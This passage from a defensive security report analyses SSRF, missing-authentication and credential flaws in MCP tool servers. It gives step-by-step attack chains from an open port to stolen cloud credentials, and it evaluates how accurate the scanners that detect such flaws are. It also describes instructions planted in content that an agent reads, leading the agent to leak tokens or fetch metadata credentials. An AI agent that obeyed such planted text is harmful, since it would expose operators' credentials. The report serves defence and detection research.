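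Carelessness is a poor explanation for a fault in 114 of 119 servers, though. In March 2025 the protocol strongly recommended that servers let unknown clients register themselves. It required callback addresses to use HTTPS or point to the user's own machine, but an attacker's website can easily use HTTPS. A developer could follow that guidance exactly and still be counted in the first row of the table. Carelessness is also a poor explanation for missing Origin and audience checks, because the protocol required them while its official kits left them off. Hosting platforms that publish each new server without a login add to the number of servers that accept calls from anyone.

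Unsafe defaults therefore seem to explain more of the pattern, at least for the most common flaws. They explain less of the 40.55%, because some operators leave their servers open on purpose. A demonstration, or a tool that only searches public documents, may not need a login. It would help to know whether servers built with newer kits are open less often than those built with older ones.

If defaults, rather than carelessness, are the main cause, a few maintainers can do more than training, code review and scanning, which have to reach each developer separately. A kit could prevent a server from listening on an outside address without authentication unless the developer explicitly marks it as public, and a hosting platform could put a login in front of every new deployment. Zhou and colleagues also want more of the protocol's recommendations, such as limits on callback addresses, to become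 requirements. That alone may not achieve much, since the Origin check was a "must" for over a year before the kits turned on the protection by default.

Safer defaults can break programs that depend on the old behaviour. This is probably why the Python and TypeScript fixes take effect only when developers change a setting, which leaves those who don't read the advisory unprotected. A new default also doesn't protect a server that nobody updates. The operator of an existing server can test it by sending a harmless tool call without credentials from a machine outside the network. If the tool runs, the server accepts calls from anyone.

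## What can an attacker do when the weaknesses combine?

These weaknesses do far more damage together than alone. Missing authentication lets an attacker call a tool such as `fetch_page`, SSRF lets the call reach an internal service, and a credential from that service lets the attacker act with the operator's permissions. If the tool reads only public pages, a stranger gains little by calling it, because they can already read those pages. An SSRF fault is harder to exploit if the server rejects unknown callers, and a cloud machine's credentials are fairly safe while only that machine can request them.

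An exposed credential can also let an attacker past a login. If a server accepts a fixed token that appears in its published code, anyone who reads the code can call it. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, a study of decoy systems, describes attackers using the default master key of LiteLLM, a gateway that stores an organisation's keys for models from many companies.

The security company TrendAI found that flaws in MCP servers, such as unrestricted file access and missing authentication, frequently occur together.

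### From an open port to a cloud role

Suppose the example server runs on a virtual machine in Amazon's cloud. Its operator has given the machine a role (a set of permissions that programs on the machine can use) that lets them read all the company's stored files. The older version of the metadata service is still enabled.

The attacker scans the internet for open ports, finds port 8000 and requests the server's list of tools. The server returns `fetch_page` and its input. Authentication would stop the attack at this step, because the server would reject the request.

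The attacker then calls `fetch_page` with the address of the metadata service, and line 5 passes the address to the HTTP library. The destination check in `safe_get` would refuse the address before sending anything.

Without that check, the metadata service replies with the role's name, and another call gets the role's temporary credentials. Requiring a session token would stop the attack here, since `fetch_page` can't obtain one.

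Line 7 returns the credentials, and the attacker uses them from another computer to read the company's files. The credentials expire, but the attacker can repeat the call to get new ones as long as the server stays open. The remaining control is a narrow role. *Otto Support*, an article on MCP faults by the security company Bishop Fox, notes that what the attacker can do next depends on the role's privileges. Credentials for a role that could read only one folder of public documents would be almost useless to the attacker.

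This attack does not use the hardcoded key on line 1, so removing every secret from the code would not prevent the theft of the cloud credentials.

A planted sentence bypasses only the first of these four controls, authentication. The destination check also protects other internal services, so it is probably the most valuable single fix for this tool.

### mcp-atlassian

Atlassian sells Jira, which teams use to track work, and Confluence, a company wiki. The most popular open-source MCP server for the two products, mcp-atlassian, is unofficial and has over 40 tools. *MCPwnfluence*, written by Pluto Security, which discovered the server's weaknesses, reports more than four million downloads. Pluto's researchers examined the server because they had found it in almost every environment they explored.

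When an operator chose the HTTP transport, the server listened on every network interface and required no authentication. These unsafe defaults exposed two further faults:

- A caller could name the address of a Jira or Confluence site in a request header, and the server would send its own requests there without checking the address. This is the SSRF fault, CVE-2026-27826, with a severity of 8.2.
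- The tool for downloading Confluence attachments would save a file anywhere the server's process could write. This is a path traversal fault, meaning that a caller can make a program use files outside the intended folder. Its number is CVE-2026-27825 and its severity is 9.1.

An attacker on the same network, such as the Wi-Fi in a café, could combine them as follows:

1. The attacker opens a session and sends a header that names the attacker's own machine as the Confluence site.
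2. The attacker calls the tool for uploading attachments and gives it the path of a private file, such as a login key or a file of cloud credentials. The server reads the file and sends it to the attacker's machine.
3. The attacker calls the download tool. The server fetches an "attachment" from the attacker's machine and writes it over a file that the computer runs whenever the user opens a terminal.
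4. The user opens a terminal, and the attacker's code runs.

Here the server sends the forged request out to the attacker's machine and treats that machine as the company's wiki, whereas in the cloud example the request goes to an internal service that the attacker can't reach directly. An allowlist containing the company's own Atlassian site would stop this attack, but a check that blocks only private addresses would not if the attacker's machine had a public address.

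A reviewer who reads only the tools' code could also miss the SSRF fault. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Atlassian package* (2026) places it in the code that processes headers before any tool's handler runs.

Pluto Security warns in its summary that anyone on the local network could run code "as root", with full control of the machine. That is true only where the server runs as root. This is common inside containers, but root in a container doesn't automatically control the machine outside it. On a developer's laptop, the code would normally have the user's permissions, which are still enough to read the user's keys. The researchers demonstrated the attack and had seen no criminal use of it when they published.

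On 10 February 2026 the researchers asked the project to turn on private vulnerability reporting, and they filed their reports on 19 February, once it was on. Five days later Hyeonsoo Lee, the sole lead maintainer, released version 0.17.0, which fixed both faults. A copy of the server on Docker Hub, a site that distributes ready-made containers, remained vulnerable until Docker updated it in early March.

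The repair in version 0.17.0 was also incomplete, because it refused private addresses but didn't prevent DNS rebinding. GitLab's *GHSA-489g-7rxv-6c8q* (2026), published on 10 July, explains that an attacker could still use rebinding to reach a cloud metadata service. The advisory still describes the attack as unauthenticated, five months after the first report. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-27826* (2026) gives the bypass a severity of 6.5 and lists version 0.22.0 as the fix.

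The upload tool remained vulnerable for just as long. Pluto Security had described how attackers could use it to steal files, but the February fix restricted only download paths. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-73498 Detail*, the tool could read any file available to the server until version 0.22.0. An attacker could plant a sentence that made an agent use the tool to disclose the server's environment variables, including the Confluence token.

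Version 0.17.0 added a domain allowlist, but operators had to turn it on. Without it, a header naming an attacker's public server would presumably have passed the new check, and the upload tool could still have sent private files there.

### MarkItDown

Microsoft's MarkItDown converts documents to Markdown, a text format that models read easily. Its MCP server's `convert_to_markdown` tool takes a document's address, and in January 2026 the security company BlueRock reported that the tool accepted any address. Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways* explains that on an Amazon machine with the older metadata service, a caller could have the tool fetch the machine's cloud credentials. Depending on the permissions those credentials carry, the caller might then take over the whole cloud account.

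Microsoft told the news site Dark Reading that the scenario "does not create significant risk for our customers". It argued that a user would have to deliberately use the feature in a way it was not designed for.

Microsoft had received a related report in December 2025. OX Security's *MarkItDown MCP Exposes Developer Machines to File Theft* shows that the same tool also accepts local file addresses and returns the files' contents. Microsoft replied that this was "working as designed". The server has the same privileges as the user who starts it. According to its documentation, it has no authentication. By default, it accepts connections only from its own machine.

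A malicious program that already runs under the user's account can usually read the user's files without the converter. The converter gives it new access only if the program runs under another account, or in a sandbox that blocks the files but not the connection to the server. This weakens the part of OX Security's report that calls the fault a local privilege escalation.

Microsoft's position is weaker on the cloud credentials. Listening only on `127.0.0.1` keeps other machines from calling the converter, but it doesn't restrict where the converter sends its requests. If an agent on the same cloud machine reads a page with a planted instruction and passes the metadata address to the converter, the converter fetches the credentials even though the user has done nothing unusual. The server's documentation, which Socket reproduces, and Bishop Fox both recommend the local setting. An operator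 who follows that advice on a cloud machine also needs a destination check or the hardened metadata service.

### From demonstrations to live servers

Pluto Security, OX Security and Wiz have each demonstrated attacks in a laboratory, which shows that the attacks work in particular configurations. In Wiz's demonstration against LiteLLM, as summarised by Security Arsenal, the researchers started with a default or predictable master key, went through MCP sessions that required no authentication, and gained control of the gateway's machine and its cloud credentials. Security Arsenal says this "is not a theoretical attack", and the demonstration does show that the steps work in sequence, but it can't show whether criminals have used them.

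Confirming a fault on a live server is stronger evidence because it shows that someone runs the software in the vulnerable configuration. The security company Tenable did this with the public MCP server for Microsoft Learn, Microsoft's documentation site. The description given to models for one tool required URLs to come from the microsoft.com domain, but the server didn't enforce this. Anyone, even without logging in, could make the server connect to any host and return the response.

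Such a test confirms that the flaw exists, but not how much damage an attacker could do with it. A server that fetches any URL may run on an isolated network with nothing valuable on it, and responsible researchers won't steal credentials to find out. In the open customer database that Zhou and colleagues found, it was clear what data was at risk, although they reported no theft.

### The MLflow attacks

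In August 2026, criminals began exploiting an SSRF flaw in MLflow to try to steal cloud credentials. MLflow is a machine-learning platform, not a tool server. Teams use it to manage models and agents from development to deployment, and it has more than 60 million monthly downloads.

MLflow can notify other programs of model changes through webhooks, which are requests sent to a chosen URL. Its function for testing webhooks sends a request to that URL and returns the response. Arghire reports in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* that the default server offered this function without authentication. An outsider could therefore choose the destination and read the reply, as with `fetch_page`.

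MLflow's developers added SSRF protection in version 3.10.0, but MITRE's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026) records that redirects and DNS rebinding could both bypass it. The vulnerability has a severity score of 9.3. Version 3.15.0 fixed both bypasses.

The security company watchTowr saw attacks within hours after the fault received its CVE number. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the fault to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities and urged federal agencies to install the fix within two weeks.

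Arghire's article describes attackers stealing credentials, but the evidence that watchTowr's analyst Yordan Ganchev gave to Cyber Daily shows only attempts to extract them from internal addresses. That evidence comes from honeypots, decoy systems that record what attackers do. It leaves little doubt about what the attackers wanted or how they tried to get it, but it doesn't establish how many real organisations lost credentials.

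### Attacks on tool servers

The clearest reported case of criminals exploiting a tool server involves nginx-ui, a web interface for managing the web server nginx. Its developers added MCP support so that an AI assistant could change nginx's configuration. The MCP server had one address where clients opened a connection and another where they sent tool calls, and only the first required a login. A list of permitted callers was supposed to protect both, but it was empty by default, and the program treated an empty list as permission for everyone.

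Pluto Security, which found the fault in nginx-ui (CVE-2026-33032, severity 9.8), showed that an attacker could use the tools to rewrite the configuration and send a website's traffic through the attacker's machine. A search in March 2026 or soon after found 2,689 copies of nginx-ui exposed to the internet, though some may not have run a vulnerable version.

The attack steps Pluto Security lists begin with a request that opens a session and includes the server's secret. Only the tool call that follows needs no login, although Pluto Security says the attack needs no credentials. An attacker probably has to obtain that secret or someone else's session ID first, so an exposed credential may be part of this chain too.

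The Hacker News (2026) reports that the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future listed the fault among 31 that attackers exploited in March. VulnCheck added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 13 April, according to SC Media. Pluto Security cites both listings but names no victim and doesn't describe what the attackers did with the access. The case supports the claim that criminals attack unauthenticated MCP tools, but it doesn't involve SSRF.

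Microsoft (2026) investigated an intrusion into a LiteLLM gateway and considers it likely that the attackers entered through a function for testing MCP servers. This function runs any command the caller supplies. It normally requires a login, but a flaw in another component could let an outsider bypass the login.

Once inside, the attackers read the gateway's environment variables, which held model provider keys and a database login. They used that login to copy more keys from the database. They also prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency and set up a way to return.

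Wiz saw attackers use the same test function on its decoys over 90 days. They also exploited a separate fault in LiteLLM's MCP gateway. When the gateway failed to validate a caller's token, it gave the caller unrestricted access, so even a one-character token worked.

The attackers' motives seem mostly financial. They can mine cryptocurrency or sell access to models that someone else pays for. Techzine describes a campaign from January 2026 that supplied a marketplace for such access, and lists MCP servers without access controls among the weaknesses that attackers were exploiting.

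There appears to be no public report of criminals using the whole chain against an MCP server, from an unauthenticated tool call through SSRF to stolen cloud credentials. However, CRN's *Hackers Target AWS IMDS And EC2 To Steal Credentials* reports a similar attempt elsewhere, in which attackers tried to reach Amazon's metadata service through a web service that used Pandoc, a document converter like MarkItDown.

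One possible reason for the gap is that attackers often have an easier route. The intruders in the LiteLLM case could run commands, so they could read the keys directly without forging a request. Another possible reason is that theft through a fetch tool may be hard to notice. It can consist of a few ordinary-looking tool calls that change no files and start no programs, and many operators may not record where their tools send requests.

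Those records can be useful even when SSRF is not the attackers' main method. Microsoft also investigated an intrusion into RAGFlow, a platform that lets models answer questions from a collection of documents. The server fetched a URL for a service that detects such requests, which suggests that someone was testing it for SSRF. Several days later, attackers ran code on the server and installed a program to capture newly entered model keys. Microsoft couldn't determine which fault let them run the code. An operator who had noticed the odd request would have had several days to respond.

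## How are the weaknesses detected, and how accurate are the detectors?

Some detectors read a server's code, and others examine what the server sends its clients or how it behaves when called. All of them raise some false alarms and miss some real faults. Precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are real, and the miss rate is the share of real faults it fails to report. A detector can have perfect precision and still miss nearly all the faults if it raises very few alarms.

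Precision is easier to measure than the miss rate, because a researcher only has to check the weaknesses a detector reports. Measuring the miss rate requires knowing where all the weaknesses are.

### Pattern matching

A pattern matcher searches code for text that often accompanies a fault. Three simple patterns would cover the example server:

- a call to an HTTP function with a variable as its argument (line 5)
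- a string stored under a name that contains "key", "token" or "password" (line 1)
- the address `0.0.0.0` (line 10)

The search takes moments and doesn't require running the server, so it suits surveys of thousands of repositories. But the same patterns match harmless code. If the developer switched to `safe_get`, the first pattern could still match the request inside that function, because the pattern ignores the checks above the request. The third would match a server whose login code is in another file. Patterns also miss faults that have no text to match. If line 10 gave no address and the library listened on every interface by default, the third pattern would find nothing.

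Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, measured how often such findings are correct. The scanner applied 31 patterns to code from 14,353 MCP servers, ignoring comments and sample keys from vendors' documentation. Kraishan took 42 findings from each class of weakness, at most one per server, shuffled them and judged each by hand against written rules.

In samples of 42 findings per class, 30 were real for unvalidated fetches and 30 for unauthenticated exposure, a precision of 0.71 for each. Only 16 were real for insecure secrets, a precision of 0.38. Samples this small leave wide margins (0.56 to 0.83 for the first two classes and 0.25 to 0.53 for secrets), but the ranges don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

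Kraishan found that patterns detect faults well when the faults have a narrow, recognisable form, and poorly when they depend on how the program uses a value. The exceptions built into the patterns "cannot reach semantics". Secrets are also hard to detect because the program often doesn't show whether a string is a working credential. For example, line 1 exposes a credential only if the conversion service accepts the string. The printed string, `EXAMPLE-KEY`, is a placeholder, so an alarm about it would be false.

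Kraishan's rules also count undecidable findings as false alarms. This probably lowers the score for secrets most, since a reader can often trace a URL through the code but can't tell from the code whether a key is live or revoked. The paper doesn't break down the 26 false alarms, so this is an inference.

One person did all the labelling. The margins above account for sampling error but not for errors of judgement, and another rater might label some cases differently. For example, people could reasonably disagree about whether a development server that listens on every interface is a fault.

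Kraishan also read 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing. Two of them (1.7%) contained a real issue, in both cases involving a forwarded token. The scanner had found nothing in about 244,000 files in total. If the 120 were typical, it missed something in around 4,000 of those files, which is close to the number of findings it reported (4,719). The estimate is rough, because two cases are compatible with anything from about 1,200 to 14,400 files. Kraishan acknowledges that the sample can't establish the scanner's overall miss rate.

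### One scanner, two very different scores

Semgrep is a popular scanner that matches patterns against code structure instead of raw text. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) combined Semgrep with a program that locates a server's tools. It inspected 41 of the flagged servers and confirmed weaknesses in 37, a precision of 90%. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran Semgrep alone on 100 MCP servers and confirmed 27 of its 141 reports, or 19%.

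Much of the difference probably comes from what each team counted. Li and Gao counted servers, and accepted a finding if they could see a tool's input reach a dangerous operation without a check. Zha and colleagues counted individual reports, and had to reproduce the effect on an isolated machine. Many of Semgrep's false alarms in their test concerned dangerous functions that outsiders couldn't reach or that the surrounding code restricted. Linking each alarm to a tool, as Li and Gao did, helps filter out alarms about unreachable functions.

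A precision figure therefore describes a whole procedure, including the researchers' definition of a real fault.

### Secret scanning

Secret scanners are pattern matchers for credentials. Their rules describe the formats of particular companies' keys, such as a fixed prefix followed by a set number of characters. Many also flag strings that look random. Such a scanner would find a real key on line 1 if it had a rule for the conversion service's key format or if the key looked random enough.

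The characters around a key can decide whether a scanner finds it. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, generated fake keys, placed them in different surroundings and ran three scanners on the results:

- **Gitleaks 8.21.2** missed six of the nine key types it otherwise recognised when a comma, closing bracket or ampersand came directly after the key. The key on line 1 would be safe from this fault because a quotation mark follows it. A key in the middle of a URL, with another parameter after it, would not.
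- **GitHub Autopilot**, Mishra's own scanner, had five rules that could fail when a key ended in a hyphen. The rules expected a "word boundary" after the key, where a letter, digit or underscore meets another kind of character. There is no such boundary between a hyphen and a quotation mark. If the last character is random, this affects one in 64 keys for the email service SendGrid.
- **TruffleHog 3.82.13** had no trouble with the surrounding characters but recognised only six of the ten key types in the test. It found an Amazon key ID only when the matching secret key was nearby.

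Mishra's first fix for the hyphen fault looked correct, but rerunning the same tests showed that it broke two rules in a case they had previously handled. Mishra doesn't rank the scanners, because ten key types are too few to show a reliable difference in how many keys the scanners find.

False alarms depend heavily on the code being tested. On artificial examples, Mishra's scanner raised 17 false alarms and the other two raised none. On 292,527 lines from four real projects, Mishra's scanner had the fewest findings per line, but all ten were false. Six were copies of a database URL template with the words "username" and "password" in place of real values, three were passwords in documentation examples, and one was a list of characters permitted in URLs. Similar text may also explain some of the false alarms in Kraishan's sample.

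Making a scanner stricter can reduce false alarms but risks missing more keys. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025) argues that missing a real secret is the worse error, though it acknowledges that false alarms take time to investigate and slow development. That priority makes sense for code about to become public, where a single missed key can be expensive.

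Testing a detected key with its service resolves most doubtful cases. Li and Gao ran Gitleaks on 5,659 configuration examples from the server directory mcp.so and found nine GitHub tokens. They used each token to send GitHub one request for information about the token's own account, and five still worked in July 2025. A rejection is weaker evidence than an acceptance, because the service may accept the same key for other requests.

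A secret scanner can't detect the faults on lines 5 and 10, or the forgotten debugging lines that print a key at runtime.

### Taint analysis

Taint analysis automates the search for a route from source to sink. For the example server, it would work like this:

1. The analyst marks `url` as a source and `http_get` as a sink.
2. The program traces the value of `url` through assignments and function calls. Here it goes straight from line 3 to line 5.
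3. The program raises an alarm unless the route includes a check that the analyst has marked as adequate.

Unlike a crude pattern match, this method does not flag a request to a fixed address. It can also find the fault if the developer moves `http_get` to another file and wraps it in a function with a different name.

The result depends on the analyst's lists of sources, sinks and checks. The analysis will flag the repaired server if the list of checks omits `safe_get`, and it will miss servers with faulty validation if the list includes every function that appears to validate URLs. For example, it would have reported nothing in auth-fetch-mcp 3.0.1 if the list had included `assertSafeUrl`, which, according to GitLab, let through one spelling of the machine's own address.

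Detectors also miss flaws when their list of sources is incomplete. In the French open-data server, the URL came from a dataset's record rather than the tool's argument, so an analysis that starts only from arguments could miss the flaw. In mcp-atlassian, the address came from a request header, which the server processed before any tool ran.

An SSRF analysis doesn't cover lines 1 and 10, because neither sends a caller's data into a request. An analyst could use the same technique to trace a stored key to a log or a tool's result, but would need to mark the key as a source and the log or result as a sink.

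### VIPER-MCP

VIPER-MCP, a system Sun and colleagues published in May 2026, tests each taint path by running the server, because a path in the code doesn't prove that an attack would work. A condition the analysis doesn't account for might block the attack, or the AI agent might never call the tool with a hostile argument.

VIPER-MCP's code analysis has two passes, both built on CodeQL, a program that lets analysts query code like a database. The first pass searches for unchecked paths from tool inputs to operations that could allow SSRF, command injection (input that becomes part of a system command) or path traversal. The second independently confirms each path and identifies the tool that contains it, so that the next stage can target that tool. In a test on 130 vulnerable servers, VIPER-MCP missed 45 without the second pass and 10 with both.

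VIPER-MCP then starts the server in a test environment and connects an AI agent to it. A language model writes requests intended to make the agent call the suspect tool. Monitoring code attached to the dangerous functions records what reaches them. In the main survey, Sun and colleagues counted a vulnerability only if the attack had an observable effect.

VIPER-MCP scanned 39,884 repositories and found 106 new vulnerabilities, 67 of which had CVE numbers when the paper appeared. The paper lists 66 CVEs, only nine of which involve SSRF, so there is less evidence that VIPER-MCP is good at finding SSRF than the total suggests.

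To measure errors, Sun and colleagues collected 130 servers with known vulnerabilities and 130 in which two experts had found none of the relevant kinds. They compared VIPER-MCP with MCPSafetyScanner, which uses AI agents to probe servers, and with Cisco's scanner, which has a model judge tool descriptions and other server metadata.

| Detector | Vulnerable servers missed (of 130) | Miss rate | Benign servers flagged (of 130) | False-alarm rate |
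|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 10 | 7.7% | 0 | 0% |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 83 | 63.8% | 56 | 43.1% |
| Cisco's scanner | 95 | 73.1% | 32 | 24.6% |

VIPER-MCP had an advantage in this test because it had already found the vulnerabilities in 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers. The other 63 came from public vulnerability records and are a fairer test.

The paper doesn't say how the ten misses were divided between the two groups, but it attributes them to kinds of fault that VIPER-MCP doesn't check for, such as SQL injection (input that becomes part of a database command). The faults that VIPER-MCP itself discovered are all of kinds it checks for, so the misses are probably all among the other 63. If so, the miss rate on those servers is 10 ÷ 63, or 15.9%, about twice the published figure.

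That would still be a good result, and it includes faults outside the system's intended scope. But it isn't directly comparable with the other detectors' 63.8% and 73.1%, which cover all 130 servers. A fair comparison would need those detectors' results on the same 63 servers.

Those 63 were also relatively easy to test. The researchers excluded code in programming languages that VIPER-MCP doesn't support, and they could rebuild and run every server. In ordinary use, some servers won't start without an outside service that the tester doesn't have.

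The absence of false alarms is more convincing, because VIPER-MCP has to get hostile input to a dangerous function before it reports a fault. A test of 130 benign servers makes a false-alarm rate above about 2.3% unlikely, though it can't prove that the rate is zero.

The miss rate also depends on the language model. VIPER-MCP detected 120 of the vulnerable servers with GPT-5.4. In a separate experiment with five other models, the best combination detected 88. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to write and assess the attacks, the system detected at most two, because the model refused to help.

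VIPER-MCP takes about 15 minutes per server on average, most of it for the confirmation stage. It should report line 5 of the example server, but it does not check authentication, deployment settings or stored credentials. Even for SSRF, it could miss a tool that makes its requests only through an automated browser, because its list of sinks for JavaScript and TypeScript includes functions such as `fetch` and `axios` but no command for opening a page in such a browser.

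### Judging a tool by its description

Description-based scanners give a language model the information a server sends to its clients, such as the names, descriptions and inputs of its tools. They don't need the source code, so they can examine servers whose code is private.

For the example server, the model would receive the tool's name, its `url` input and the sentence "Fetch a web page and return its text." It could sensibly warn that such a tool might reach internal addresses. But the description would be the same if line 5 called `safe_get`, so even a perfect model couldn't tell the faulty server from the repaired one.

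In the test by Sun and colleagues, Cisco's scanner flagged 35 of the 130 vulnerable servers (27%) and 32 of the 130 benign ones (25%), so it was almost as likely to flag a benign server as a vulnerable one. If an organisation scanned 1,000 servers, of which 50 were vulnerable, the scanner would raise about 13 correct alarms and 234 false ones at those rates. About 5% of its alarms would be correct, roughly what the organisation would get by choosing servers at random.

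Sun and colleagues explain that the model tended to flag tools for having powerful functions, even legitimate ones, while the real faults were in how the code handled parameters. MCPSafetyScanner does call the tools, but without access to the code to guide its tests. It flagged more benign servers (56) than vulnerable ones (47).

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to both scanners. The experts had checked the benign servers only for the kinds of fault that VIPER-MCP could in principle find. If another scanner correctly flagged one of these servers for missing authentication, the test would count that as a false alarm. Sun and colleagues also changed MCPSafetyScanner's prompt so that the scanner gave a yes-or-no verdict instead of a written report.

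Descriptions are more useful for finding instructions aimed at the model, because the text itself is the attack. Comparing descriptions with the server's behaviour can also reveal a fault, as it did when Tenable examined the Microsoft Learn server.

Cisco's scanner also has a mode that compares each tool's code with its description. This mode produced only two reports on the 100 servers that Zha and colleagues examined, and both were false. It also misses weaknesses in tools whose code matches their descriptions, such as `fetch_page` in the example server.

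### Giving the model the code

A language model can detect weaknesses better if it reads the implementation. In November 2026, Zha and colleagues compared five detectors, including their own system, SCAN-MCP, on the same 100 servers. SCAN-MCP extracts the code behind each tool, has a model propose routes from untrusted input to dangerous operations, and then filters the proposals. The researchers tried to reproduce every detector's reports on an isolated machine.

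| Detector | Confirmed reports | All reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN-MCP | 124 | 150 | 83% |
| Language model reading the whole repository | 64 | 126 | 51% |
| AI-Infra-Guard, a model-based scanner from Tencent | 70 | 191 | 37% |
| Semgrep | 27 | 141 | 19% |
| Cisco's scanner, comparing code with descriptions | 0 | 2 | 0% |

The researchers counted a report as unconfirmed if they couldn't set up what they needed to test it, such as a login or storage service. Some of the unconfirmed reports may therefore describe real weaknesses.

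SCAN-MCP traded coverage for precision. It confirmed 105 faults that involved a single tool, but the model reading whole repositories confirmed 44 that SCAN-MCP had missed. SCAN-MCP therefore found at most 105 of 149 such faults, or about 70%. Removing its filters raised confirmed faults from 124 to 168, but it also raised unconfirmed reports from 26 to 351. That extra work might be acceptable to a team reviewing one important server, but probably not to a directory screening thousands.

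SCAN-MCP can also find faults that arise only when two or more tools on a server work together. In one example, a tool that runs commands blocks dangerous ones, but another tool can write a blocked command to a file that the first tool can then run. A taint analysis that follows only function calls would miss this connection because neither tool calls the other. The researchers confirmed 19 of 20 reports of such multi-tool faults.

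These results cover many kinds of vulnerability. SSRF is one of SCAN-MCP's categories, but the paper doesn't report its precision for SSRF separately.

### Probing a running server

Live probing is the most direct way to detect missing authentication. The test call without credentials described earlier shows whether an operator has put a login in front of a server, which the source code may not show. Probing is much less useful for hardcoded credentials, because it won't reveal the key on line 1 unless the server includes it in a result or an error message.

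Padilla's Corvus, from July 2026, automates such tests. It has 34 modules, of which 13 examine the information a server publishes and 21 interact with the server. To test for SSRF, Corvus looks for tools that accept a URL and calls them with the address of Amazon's metadata service, the name of Google's, and an address that Padilla controls. It reports SSRF if the reply contains text typical of a metadata service, such as `instance-id`, or if the call takes at least five seconds longer than a comparison call to the same tool.

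One of the paper's main examples came from the timing test. A document-processing server called epwforge had a `fetch_url` tool that accepted any address. When Corvus gave it the address of Amazon's metadata service, the call took 11.9 seconds, while the comparison call took 0.3 seconds. Padilla concluded that the server could reach the metadata service and, by implication, that its cloud credentials were accessible.

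### What an 11.9-second delay can show

The delay is reasonable evidence that the server tried to connect, because a tool that checked the address and refused it would normally have replied at once. Accepting the address is a fault in itself, and the maintainer fixed it by restricting the tool to approved domains. In the paper's ethics section, Padilla claims only that the server was opening connections to the address.

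On its own, the 11.9-second delay is, if anything, evidence that the metadata service was unreachable. Such a service is very close to the machine it serves and normally replies within milliseconds. If nothing answers at an address, or a firewall silently discards the request, the program typically waits and tries again before giving up several seconds later.

Padilla reports that the test retrieved no content from Amazon's service, which supports the same conclusion. A plain request to the older version of the service returns a list of entries, which Corvus would recognise if the tool passed it on.

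The delay could have other causes. The service may have rejected the request because it lacked a session token, and the tool may have retried several times. The server may also have been busy or still starting up. Repeating both calls several times in random order would help rule out a temporary slowdown, but the paper gives only one pair of times.

The paper is also inconsistent about the comparison call. The case study describes a destination that networks can't route to, while the ethics section describes a benign request. If the call went to an ordinary page, 0.3 seconds is how long the tool takes when a connection succeeds. If it went to an unroutable address, some failed connections end quickly on this server, and the metadata address might have behaved differently because something was there. The second reading is more favorable to Padilla's conclusion, but it doesn't establish that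 the service replied.

The timing test can also miss a server that reaches the service. If the reply arrives in a few milliseconds and the tool returns only a short confirmation, there is no delay or telltale text to detect.

Padilla manually verified the 68 vulnerabilities the study reported but hasn't yet measured the precision or miss rate of the individual modules. Rechecking the findings may be difficult, since 193 of the 464 servers confirmed in one scan had disappeared three days later.

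### Callbacks

A callback gives clearer evidence than a delay. The tester passes the tool a URL on a machine they control, then watches for a request to arrive. The tester can use a different URL for each call to match every request to the call that caused it. This works even if the tool returns nothing. Corvus includes such an address, but Padilla's account of epwforge relies on timing.

A callback is most informative for a tool with a narrow purpose. If a tool that should search one company's documentation contacts the tester's machine, its allowlist is missing or broken. A callback from `fetch_page` shows only that the tool can fetch a public page, as its description says, and the repaired version with `safe_get` would send the same request.

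To test whether a tool will contact a forbidden address, the tester needs a service listening at such an address. With the operator's permission, they can start a harmless one at a private address on the server's network, or run a copy of the server in a test network. If the tool's request reaches the listener, the address check has failed. If nothing arrives, the tester still has to look at the code or the server's logs, because a firewall may have blocked the request even though the program has no check of its own.

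The tester should also distinguish a request from a name lookup. `safe_get` looks up a hostname before it allows or blocks the connection, so a lookup alone doesn't show that the check failed.

The operator can check separately, without using the tool, whether the metadata service is reachable. A request from the server's own machine will show whether the service responds and whether it requires a session token.

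### The methods compared

| Method | Weaknesses it can detect | Strengths | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | All three, if the code takes a familiar form | Fast; doesn't require running the server | Checks and logins elsewhere; unsafe defaults; unfamiliar code |
| Secret scanning | Hardcoded credentials | Recognises known key formats; some scanners can test whether a key works | Unknown formats; some surrounding characters; keys that leak only at runtime |
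| Taint analysis | SSRF | Follows input across functions and files | Sources and sinks missing from its lists; faulty checks that it trusts |
| Taint analysis with confirmation | SSRF | Very few false alarms | Servers that won't run in a test environment; attacks the model fails or refuses to write |
| Language model judging descriptions | None reliably | Doesn't need source code; can find instructions aimed at the model | Everything the description leaves out, including address checks |
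| Language model reading code | SSRF, along with many other faults | Can connect several tools; works across programming languages | Real faults that its filters discard; settings outside the code |
| Live probing | Missing authentication; SSRF | Tests the server as the operator has deployed it | Local stdio servers; keys that never appear in a reply; delays with several possible causes |

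## How common are they, and why do the counts disagree?

Published estimates of the share of MCP servers with an SSRF fault range from under 1% to more than a third. The two highest come from security companies. Equixly's *MCP Servers* (2025) gives 30%, and the blog post *Old Bug, New Delivery* (2026) reports that BlueRock found 36.7%. Estimates for missing authentication vary even more. The counts disagree partly because detectors differ in accuracy, but also because the researchers examined different servers and counted different things.

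| Weakness | Share | Examined | Counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSRF | 30% | Popular servers, number not given | "Unrestricted URL fetching" | Equixly |
| SSRF | 36.7% | Over 7,000 servers | "Potentially vulnerable" servers | BlueRock, in *Old Bug, New Delivery* |
| SSRF | 7.0% | 414 live servers | Alarms from an automated test | Padilla |
| SSRF | 1.33%, or 0.95% corrected | Code of 14,353 servers | A suspicious pattern | Kraishan |
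| Missing authentication | 91.8% | 414 live servers | Servers without OAuth | Padilla |
| Missing authentication | 40.55% | 7,973 live servers | Servers that required no credentials | Zhou and colleagues |
| Missing authentication | 9.57%, or 6.83% corrected | Code of 14,353 servers | Signs of open network access | Kraishan |
| Exposed secrets | 0.69%, or 0.26% corrected | Code of 14,353 servers | A suspicious pattern | Kraishan |
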